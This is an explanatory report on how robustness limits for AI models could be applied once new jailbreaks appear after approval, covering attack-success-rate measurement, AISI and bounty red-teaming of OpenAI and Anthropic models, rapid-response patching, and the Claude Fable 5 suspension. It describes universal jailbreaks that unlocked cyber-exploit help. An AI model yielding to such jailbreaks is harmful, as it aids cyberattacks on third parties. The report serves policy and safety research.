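# Continuing compliance when new jailbreaks appear after an AI model is certified

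## Why a certified model can fail a test it once passed

Certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or an authorised assessor, that a product meets a requirement. Cars, medical devices and security chips go through it, and some lawmakers now want a similar approval for the most capable AI models. Such an approval could include a limit on how often people get a model to help with things its developer has ruled out. A model can meet that limit on the day of the test and exceed it a few months later, even though nobody has changed the model, because attackers have found new jailbreaks.

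### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and gets it to help with such requests. Many jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak works for many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one, so anyone who has it has something close to the unrestricted model.

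A jailbreak's seriousness depends on more than its scope. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposes grading each jailbreak on four axes: how many kinds of request it works for, whether it keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the help is, and how many people could reproduce it. The percentage of attempts that succeed is a poor measure of the last two.

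Safeguards are measures that stop misuse. They include refusal training, account monitoring, limits on who gets access, and classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, groups safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a user who already has access from obtaining harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. AISI includes maintenance because safeguards that are robust enough at release may not stay so as new jailbreaks develop, and it recommends that developers reassess them regularly.

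### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests in a test that get a harmful answer. Testers write the requests and put them to the model using a set of attack techniques, called the attack set. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which answers count as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate normally counts the goals an attacker achieves, not the attacks that work. If a tester tries one request fifty times and gets through once, that request may count as a success.

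The more times an attacker tries, the more likely at least one try is to succeed. If each try has a chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Real success rates rise less steeply because some requests are much harder than others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw this in tests of agent hijacking, a related attack in which an outsider misdirects an AI agent working for someone else. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. If every task had been equally vulnerable on every try, the formula would have predicted nearly 100%.

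The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one kind of attack when the judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 merely restated the request. The gap is too wide to ignore, although neither figure can be taken as the true rate because the target models were small and the study did not establish how accurate the stricter judge was.

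Judge error is a particular problem for a strict limit. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate includes both the harmful answers that the judge correctly flags and the harmless answers that it wrongly flags. When harmful answers are very rare, the wrongly flagged ones make up most of the rate. Under a 1% limit, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred would use up the entire allowance on a model that never gave a harmful answer.

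Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that even a single attack's success rate varies substantially with its internal settings, and that testing one variant doesn't show how much of the attack surface the others would have exposed. An attack set that lists a technique by name may therefore cover only some of its variants.

### An example model

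Suppose a regulator sets a robustness limit of 1%, the highest attack success rate the rule allows. At approval, assessors send the example model 2,000 prohibited requests once each, pairing each request with a technique drawn at random from their attack set. Six attempts succeed, a rate of 0.3%.

Since 2,000 attempts are only a sample, the assessors also want an upper bound on the true rate. A standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true rate at which six or fewer successes would still occur 5% of the time. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to certify how many attacks an AI-based filter misses. In this test, the one-sided 95% bound is about 0.6%, a rate at which the assessors would expect about 12 successes. The bound is below 1%, so the model passes. It would have passed with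 up to 12 successes.

The result depends on the rule that allows only one attempt per request. With four attempts, a 0.3% chance of success per attempt could become about 1.2%, which is over the limit, even without a new technique.

Four months later, someone finds a new jailbreak technique. The assessors run another 2,000 attempts with it, and 600 (30%) succeed. The weights and settings of the model and its classifiers have not changed.

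A first test that gave a bound of 0.6% was not necessarily wrong if a later test gives a result of 30%. The bound covers only attempts drawn in the same way from the same attack set, and the new technique wasn't in that set. Even two million attempts would only have given a more precise estimate of the old techniques' success rate. Jawad and colleagues likewise say that a shift in the mix of attacks can invalidate their certificates, and that the certificates do not cover attackers who adapt to the defence. When they allowed an attacker up to 100 tries per example, one of their filters missed no more than 7% of attacks, while two filters built with ordinary methods missed 80%. They still treat that result as a diagnostic outside the guarantee.

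The example's numbers are invented, but jumps of this size do happen. In a test published in January 2025, CAISI found that the strongest known hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time against one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers, who try to defeat safeguards so that developers can fix the weaknesses, then developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Most were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. The paper tested each defence in isolation, whereas large developers combine several, so attack success against a commercial model may not rise as much.

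### Three readings of the limit

A rule that caps the attack success rate at 1% is incomplete unless it specifies which attacks count. There are at least three ways to specify this, and whether the example model complies depends on which one the rule uses.

| Reading | Attacks that count | Example model at approval | Example model four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The attack set used at approval | Complies | Complies |
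| Current set | The attack set as it stands today | Complies | Fails, if the new technique has joined the set with enough weight |
| Any attack | Any technique that anyone finds | Fails, though nobody knows it yet | Fails |

The fixed-set reading gives a developer the most certainty. Repeating the approval test would again give a rate of around 0.3%, because the model and the attacks are unchanged. The repeat test helps check whether the developer earned the certificate honestly, but it is a poor measure of current danger, since an attacker who knows about the new technique will use it. The fixed-set reading may also encourage developers to train against the listed attacks and neglect the rest.

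Under the current-set reading, the example model complied for four months and then stopped. The date its compliance ended depends on when the keeper of the attack set adds the new technique, which could be well after attackers start using it. The verdict also depends on how the test averages its results. If a share w of all attempts uses the new technique, the overall rate is 0.3% × (1 − w) + 30% × w, which exceeds the 1% limit when w is above about 2.4%. If the new technique is one of 21 equally weighted techniques, the overall rate is 1.7% and the model fails. If it is one of 51, the rate is 0.9% and the model passes, though the technique works just as well in both cases.

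A regulator could prevent this dilution by applying the 1% limit to each technique separately, but approval would then require much more testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a single technique succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts with no successes. A set of 20 techniques would therefore need about 6,000 attempts even if none succeeded, which is more than the 2,000 in the example.

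The any-attack reading is closest to what the public presumably wants from a limit, but it is the hardest to apply. Under this reading, the example model was already over the limit when it was approved, because the weakness existed even though no one knew about it. Read literally, the rule might leave no model on the market. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, has since published a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. A regulator could show that a model breaks such a rule but could never confirm that a model meets it.

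The any-attack reading also treats very different models alike. AISI found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A limit expressed in hours of expert effort would give the developer credit for this large improvement in safety, but a rule that fails a model for any successful attack would not.

### No number in EU or US law

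As of December 2026, no EU or US law in force appears to set a numeric limit on jailbreaks, so legislators there have not yet had to choose among these readings.

In the EU, the AI Act comes closest. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines its requirements for high-risk systems, in Article 15, and for the most capable general-purpose models, in Article 55. Article 15, as given on the European Commission's page, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. It sets no threshold for robustness and leaves measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. The lifecycle requirement is hard to reconcile with testing against a fixed set of attacks, but without a threshold it does little to settle whether a model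 still complies when new attacks appear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will start to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 55 already applies, but it has no numeric threshold either.

US federal policy is currently voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. California, New York and Illinois have gone further, with laws that *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. California sets no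 substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A developer could write a percentage into its own safety framework, but the state does not set one. China, by contrast, uses numeric pass rates in its tests of generative AI services.

### Three questions for the cases

The law gives no number to interpret, so the best evidence comes from cases in which someone broke an AI model, or another kind of approved product, after its release. These cases are relevant to three questions that are easy to confuse.

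A regulator could require a new test on a fixed date, after a change to the product, or after a report of a new attack. If only product changes triggered a retest, the example model would never be retested, because that product has not changed.

Another question is how long a developer should have to patch a new jailbreak. The answer depends on whether that period starts when the finder reports the attack, when the developer reproduces it, or when it becomes public. A patch also changes the certified product, so even a fast fix may leave it unclear whether the certificate still holds.

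The third question is whether the failure is a violation. If a model fails against an attack discovered after certification, the developer might owe a penalty or might only have a new duty to act. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. A regulator could order a retest within a week, allow 30 days for a patch, and penalise the developer only for missing that deadline. Under such a rule, the regulator would judge the original approval against the fixed set and use the current set to decide what the developer has to do next.

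## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: how quickly testers found new jailbreaks after each patch

No US or EU regulator certifies frontier models against a robustness limit. The closest evidence on how long a certified model would stay compliant therefore comes from testers who attack a model, report what they find, wait for a patch and attack again. AISI did this with two OpenAI models in 2026. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, and it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing.

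### GPT-5.5: a patch that AISI could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with several layers of safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower AI model then checks those conversations and blocks answers that break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

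AISI found one jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The jailbreak also worked in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to recheck had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

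OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teamers, who ran separate campaigns. The launch configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. This is decent evidence that OpenAI closed the gaps those red-teamers reported, but weaker evidence that it closed the one AISI found. If a regulator had relied on AISI's test, its last clear result would have been a failure, and it would have had no result for the different configuration that went on sale.

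### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026, in repeated rounds. After AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards and AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model work autonomously for long periods on finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill.

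Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and close the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but it does not say outright that it closed them all. It does say that it mitigated all the findings from four private red-teaming firms before launch. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI does not report how many rounds of testing AISI ran or how long each one took. Those times would help show how many weaknesses the model has, because each patch should make the next search noticeably longer if there are only a few, while search times should stay roughly flat if there are a great many. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, which fits a model with many weaknesses better, though search times could still have risen slowly from round to round.

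### Why 0% for one attack says little about the next

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours. A single A100 chip would have needed about 80 years.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards running, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks at first, and 0% after OpenAI added mitigations.

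The drop from 10% to 0% shows that OpenAI can block a jailbreak it knows about. OpenAI already knew about this attack when it designed the mitigations, so the 0% is not an estimate of how often the next jailbreak will succeed. The example model's 0.3% at approval had the same limitation.

AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks within hours in the same model that OpenAI had searched for jailbreaks using 80 chip-years of computing. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, since AISI had inside information and OpenAI does not report AISI's jailbreaks on the CyberGym scale. Even so, a certifier who relied only on the automated search would probably have missed jailbreaks that skilled people could find in a working day.

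OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. It worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would quickly become a lot of work.

### What AISI could see and attackers cannot

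AISI's times probably overstate how fast a criminal would succeed. In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could see the reasoning of the AI model that checks answers, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and, in real time, how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary users can't see any of this. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off some mitigations and enforcement so that AISI could test one part of the system at a time. A real attacker who keeps trying also risks losing their account.

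But this access mostly helps with finding a jailbreak, and someone who already has one can generally use it without seeing the classifier labels. Attackers also outnumber testers, have no end date, and need only one of them to succeed and share the result. The six-hour figure is safest to read as the time for a well-informed expert team. Outsiders would probably need longer, but neither system card gives an estimate.

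### Whether jailbreaks are getting harder to find

AISI's earlier record shows progress. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times behind the 40-fold improvement mentioned earlier. His team broke the first model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second, which was released six months later.

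The improvement varied by type of harm and by developer. Testers took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreak times for the latest models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies credits the gains mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and sees little sign that models become robust just by getting smarter.

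He also calls time "a pretty rough metric". Testers improve too, which further complicates any rule based on time. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. The six hours a practised team needed in 2026 may therefore reflect stronger safeguards than the seven hours the same institute needed in 2025, or the difference may just reflect the switch from one kind of misuse to another.

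Anthropic's results look better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four successive designs of the company's classifiers. Red-teamers tried to find one strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

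| Classifier design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One check of request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
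| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the paper reports that they found no universal jailbreak, but that finding depends on the definition of "universal". The results count an attack as universal only if it gets answers to all eight questions, while an earlier footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would seem to qualify under the footnote's definition.

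The counts are also small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries are independent, there would be roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none at that rate. The production version is probably better than the first design, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how much better.

The third design shows that a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. The programme paid people for finding jailbreaks, but no participant found one that got the model to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in this design, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the production version.

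The tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards covered different subjects and gave testers different access, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's were several times stronger. Cyber misuse may also be harder to block, because defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help. On OpenAI's own difficult test sets, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

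### Results for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported much stronger resistance to jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits in the company's tests, nor did systematic variations on them. Four private firms found no jailbreak that got the model to give prohibited help without making it less capable. OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations. Its account of jailbreak testing includes no round by AISI, so it has nothing directly comparable to the "within hours" result for GPT-5.6.

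OpenAI also ran a fixed set of attacks against the models alone, without their classifiers. The table gives the share that each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, had been out for only two months when OpenAI published these figures. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low scores don't mean that ordinary users could break it this often. This choice also makes Astra look better, because the attacks were aimed at its predecessors. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is a reasonable check that Astra did not just memorise the attacks. But the results don't show how Astra would do against attacks built to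 beat it.

A new version can also lose protection the old one had, as happened with a later model in the family. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests before the model's release in November. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. After SecureBio's report, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused them throughout because the classifiers compensated for the weaker model, so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem.

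### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

A patch is more useful if it also stops attacks similar to the reported one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could build such a patch from very few examples. At the time, people had publicly broken some of the strongest published defences within hours of release, and the paper proposed fast repair as an alternative to building a defence that never fails.

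The researchers tested six known types of jailbreak on three language models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming requests. Another language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of one successful example of each type, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for modified versions that the classifier had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

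The example model has a 1% limit, and its new jailbreak succeeded 30% of the time. A 240-fold reduction would bring the reported attack down to about 0.13%, within the limit, but a 15-fold reduction would leave modified versions at 2%. The developer could patch the reported attack and still fail a retest that included modified versions.

The study also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. Attackers have no reason to report them, so in practice detection may take longer than the repair. Peng and colleagues say the approach's success depends on timely detection and the kind of misuse, among other things. Even a fast patch can't prevent the harm if one successful jailbreak is enough to cause it.

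Developers have since adopted much of this approach. OpenAI had a rapid-response team by the time it released GPT-5.6, and its procedure is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. Three of the five people who wrote the 2024 study also worked on Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers, a redesign prompted by two classes of attack on the previous generation. The GPT-5.6 testing rounds suggest that fixes based on example jailbreaks have generalised less well against expert testers than they did in the 2024 benchmark, although OpenAI does not say whether the jailbreaks AISI found later were variants of earlier ones or new types.

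### The argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no number of patches could eliminate every jailbreak. This is the NIST proof mentioned in the previous section, and it adapts Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The proof starts from the claim that a policy prohibits infinitely many prompts, since anyone can extend a prohibited prompt into a longer one. For any number n, only finitely many programs are n characters long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so there are prohibited prompts that none of these programs can output. If a checker could prove this about a particular prompt, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and then output it. When n is large, this search program is much shorter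 than n characters, so its output contradicts the proof it found. There are therefore true statements about prohibited prompts that the checker can never prove. A second theorem extends the argument to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this last step is the weakest part of the argument. The checker cannot prove how long a program must be to produce a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that proof. Even a useless filter that blocked every prompt would disprove the conclusion. AISI's record of breaking every system it tested is arguably better support for the conclusion than the theorem is, at least for today's safeguards.

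The proof also gives attackers no method for finding the prompts, and Vassilev expects updates to make finding them harder. NIST therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. Hours of expert effort roughly measure those resources, and a well-informed team still needed little effort to find a jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6.

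## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn after a jailbreak report and restored 19 days later

A jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it on 9 June 2026. The company shut the model down for all users in response to a US government order and restored access on 1 July, 19 days later. The jailbreak was apparently much narrower than the universal ones AISI had found in every round of testing GPT-5.6, which OpenAI still launched a few weeks after the withdrawal.

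Fable 5 was tested extensively before release, but no regulator had certified it and no US statute provided for certification. The government acted without applying any published limit on jailbreaks or published severity standard. Nobody had settled in advance what should happen if an attack was discovered after release, so officials and the company argued it out in a single day.

### What testers found before release

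Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cyber request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

The safeguards mattered because the underlying model is very good at hacking. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety report on both models, reports that Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5 could give an attacker much of that added capability.

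Several groups tried to break the safeguards before release.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks, then sometimes several malicious steps in a row |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
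| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 exchanges per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited one Firefox flaw, but found no universal jailbreak |

AISI got furthest against the safeguards Anthropic launched, although it could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. It was still testing when the model went on sale. The bounty's 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they might seem, because participants could not run highly automated attacks or go back a step after being blocked. AISI also warned against treating its times as a measure of Fable 5's robustness, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

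Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top red-teamers. This resembles a robustness limit measured in hours of expert effort, but Anthropic set it for itself and did not define a break. AISI broke the classifiers within hours if one answer to a prohibited question counts, but they were still holding at release if an attacker has to complete a long attack reliably.

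The same choice determines whether AISI's jailbreak was "universal." The jailbreak worked on several kinds of cyber question but not on whole attacks. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

The US government also took part in the red-teaming, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government did not object. Not objecting is weaker than approval, since officials had no duty to object and did not promise not to act against the model later.

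### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

Claims of jailbreaks appeared within days. Europa Press's *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a researcher had got past the filters within 48 hours and obtained material on cyberattacks and chemical processes. The report that prompted the government to act came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

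On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback.

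Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

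### An export order, with no certificate to withdraw

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions how far export law applies here, because it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and gets a reply.

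Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties only if it failed to comply with the licence requirement, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not propose a penalty for releasing a model that someone could jailbreak. The order still cost Anthropic 19 days of sales, which could easily be a bigger loss than a fine.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that this kind of letter did not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application gets. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

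Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Commerce for its legal authorities, technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), a release from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. This is basic information for a company trying to get a product back on sale.

Officials did give Axios one informal criterion: any model at or above Mythos's level of ability would have to go through the administration. They did not regard other models on the market as national security threats, because none exceeded that level. The criterion sets a threshold for the underlying model's ability but doesn't specify how hard its safeguards must be to break. This would help explain why a fairly weak jailbreak of Fable 5 alarmed officials more than stronger jailbreaks of less capable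 models.

The framework in the June executive order was voluntary, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited sources who said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case. Kessler later said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter who called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime". That seems about right, although applicants under a normal licensing regime would know what they have to show. Anthropic said it supported a statutory power to block unsafe models, which several later bills in Congress would create.

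### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials described the finding as serious. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said it came from a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

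Anthropic said the finding was narrow. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

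Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped with ordinary repairs to the same code, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris considers this kind of help the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders and doesn't count it as a bypass.

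Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the paper, which is a reason for some caution, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other security professionals took her side without having read the paper. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, counted about 100 signatures on an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, including its own.

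On the evidence made public, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak looks more accurate than the officials'. Anthropic named the models it compared, so others with the Amazon paper could repeat the check. The government released no technical evidence that the jailbreak unlocked anything close to Mythos-level hacking. AISI's results from before the release were arguably more worrying than Amazon's, and the safety report included them.

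But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers asked the model to do. Their test code contained known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. Nobody has publicly shown what the same technique would have produced on a much harder target, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Officials may have worried about that, and weaker models' success on the easier test would not have reassured them.

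The case also shows that a rule penalising every bypass can count against a model for blocking more requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon technique reached only into the margin. Other models did the same work without a jailbreak because they did not block it, so such a rule would have penalised Fable 5 but not them.

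### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and described the company as "overly confident". An official who spoke to Fox Business called the company's response reckless.

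Sources close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. They said the first call contained no details, only a demand to pull the model within 90 minutes. They also said Anthropic executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also disputed that a narrow jailbreak could justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company argued that the government would stop nearly all new frontier models if it applied that standard to everyone.

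These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic could have been willing to work on a patch but unwilling to take the model offline in the meantime, and officials who wanted it offline that afternoon could fairly have heard this as a refusal. It is hard to say more because most of the people describing the calls are unnamed and have a side to defend.

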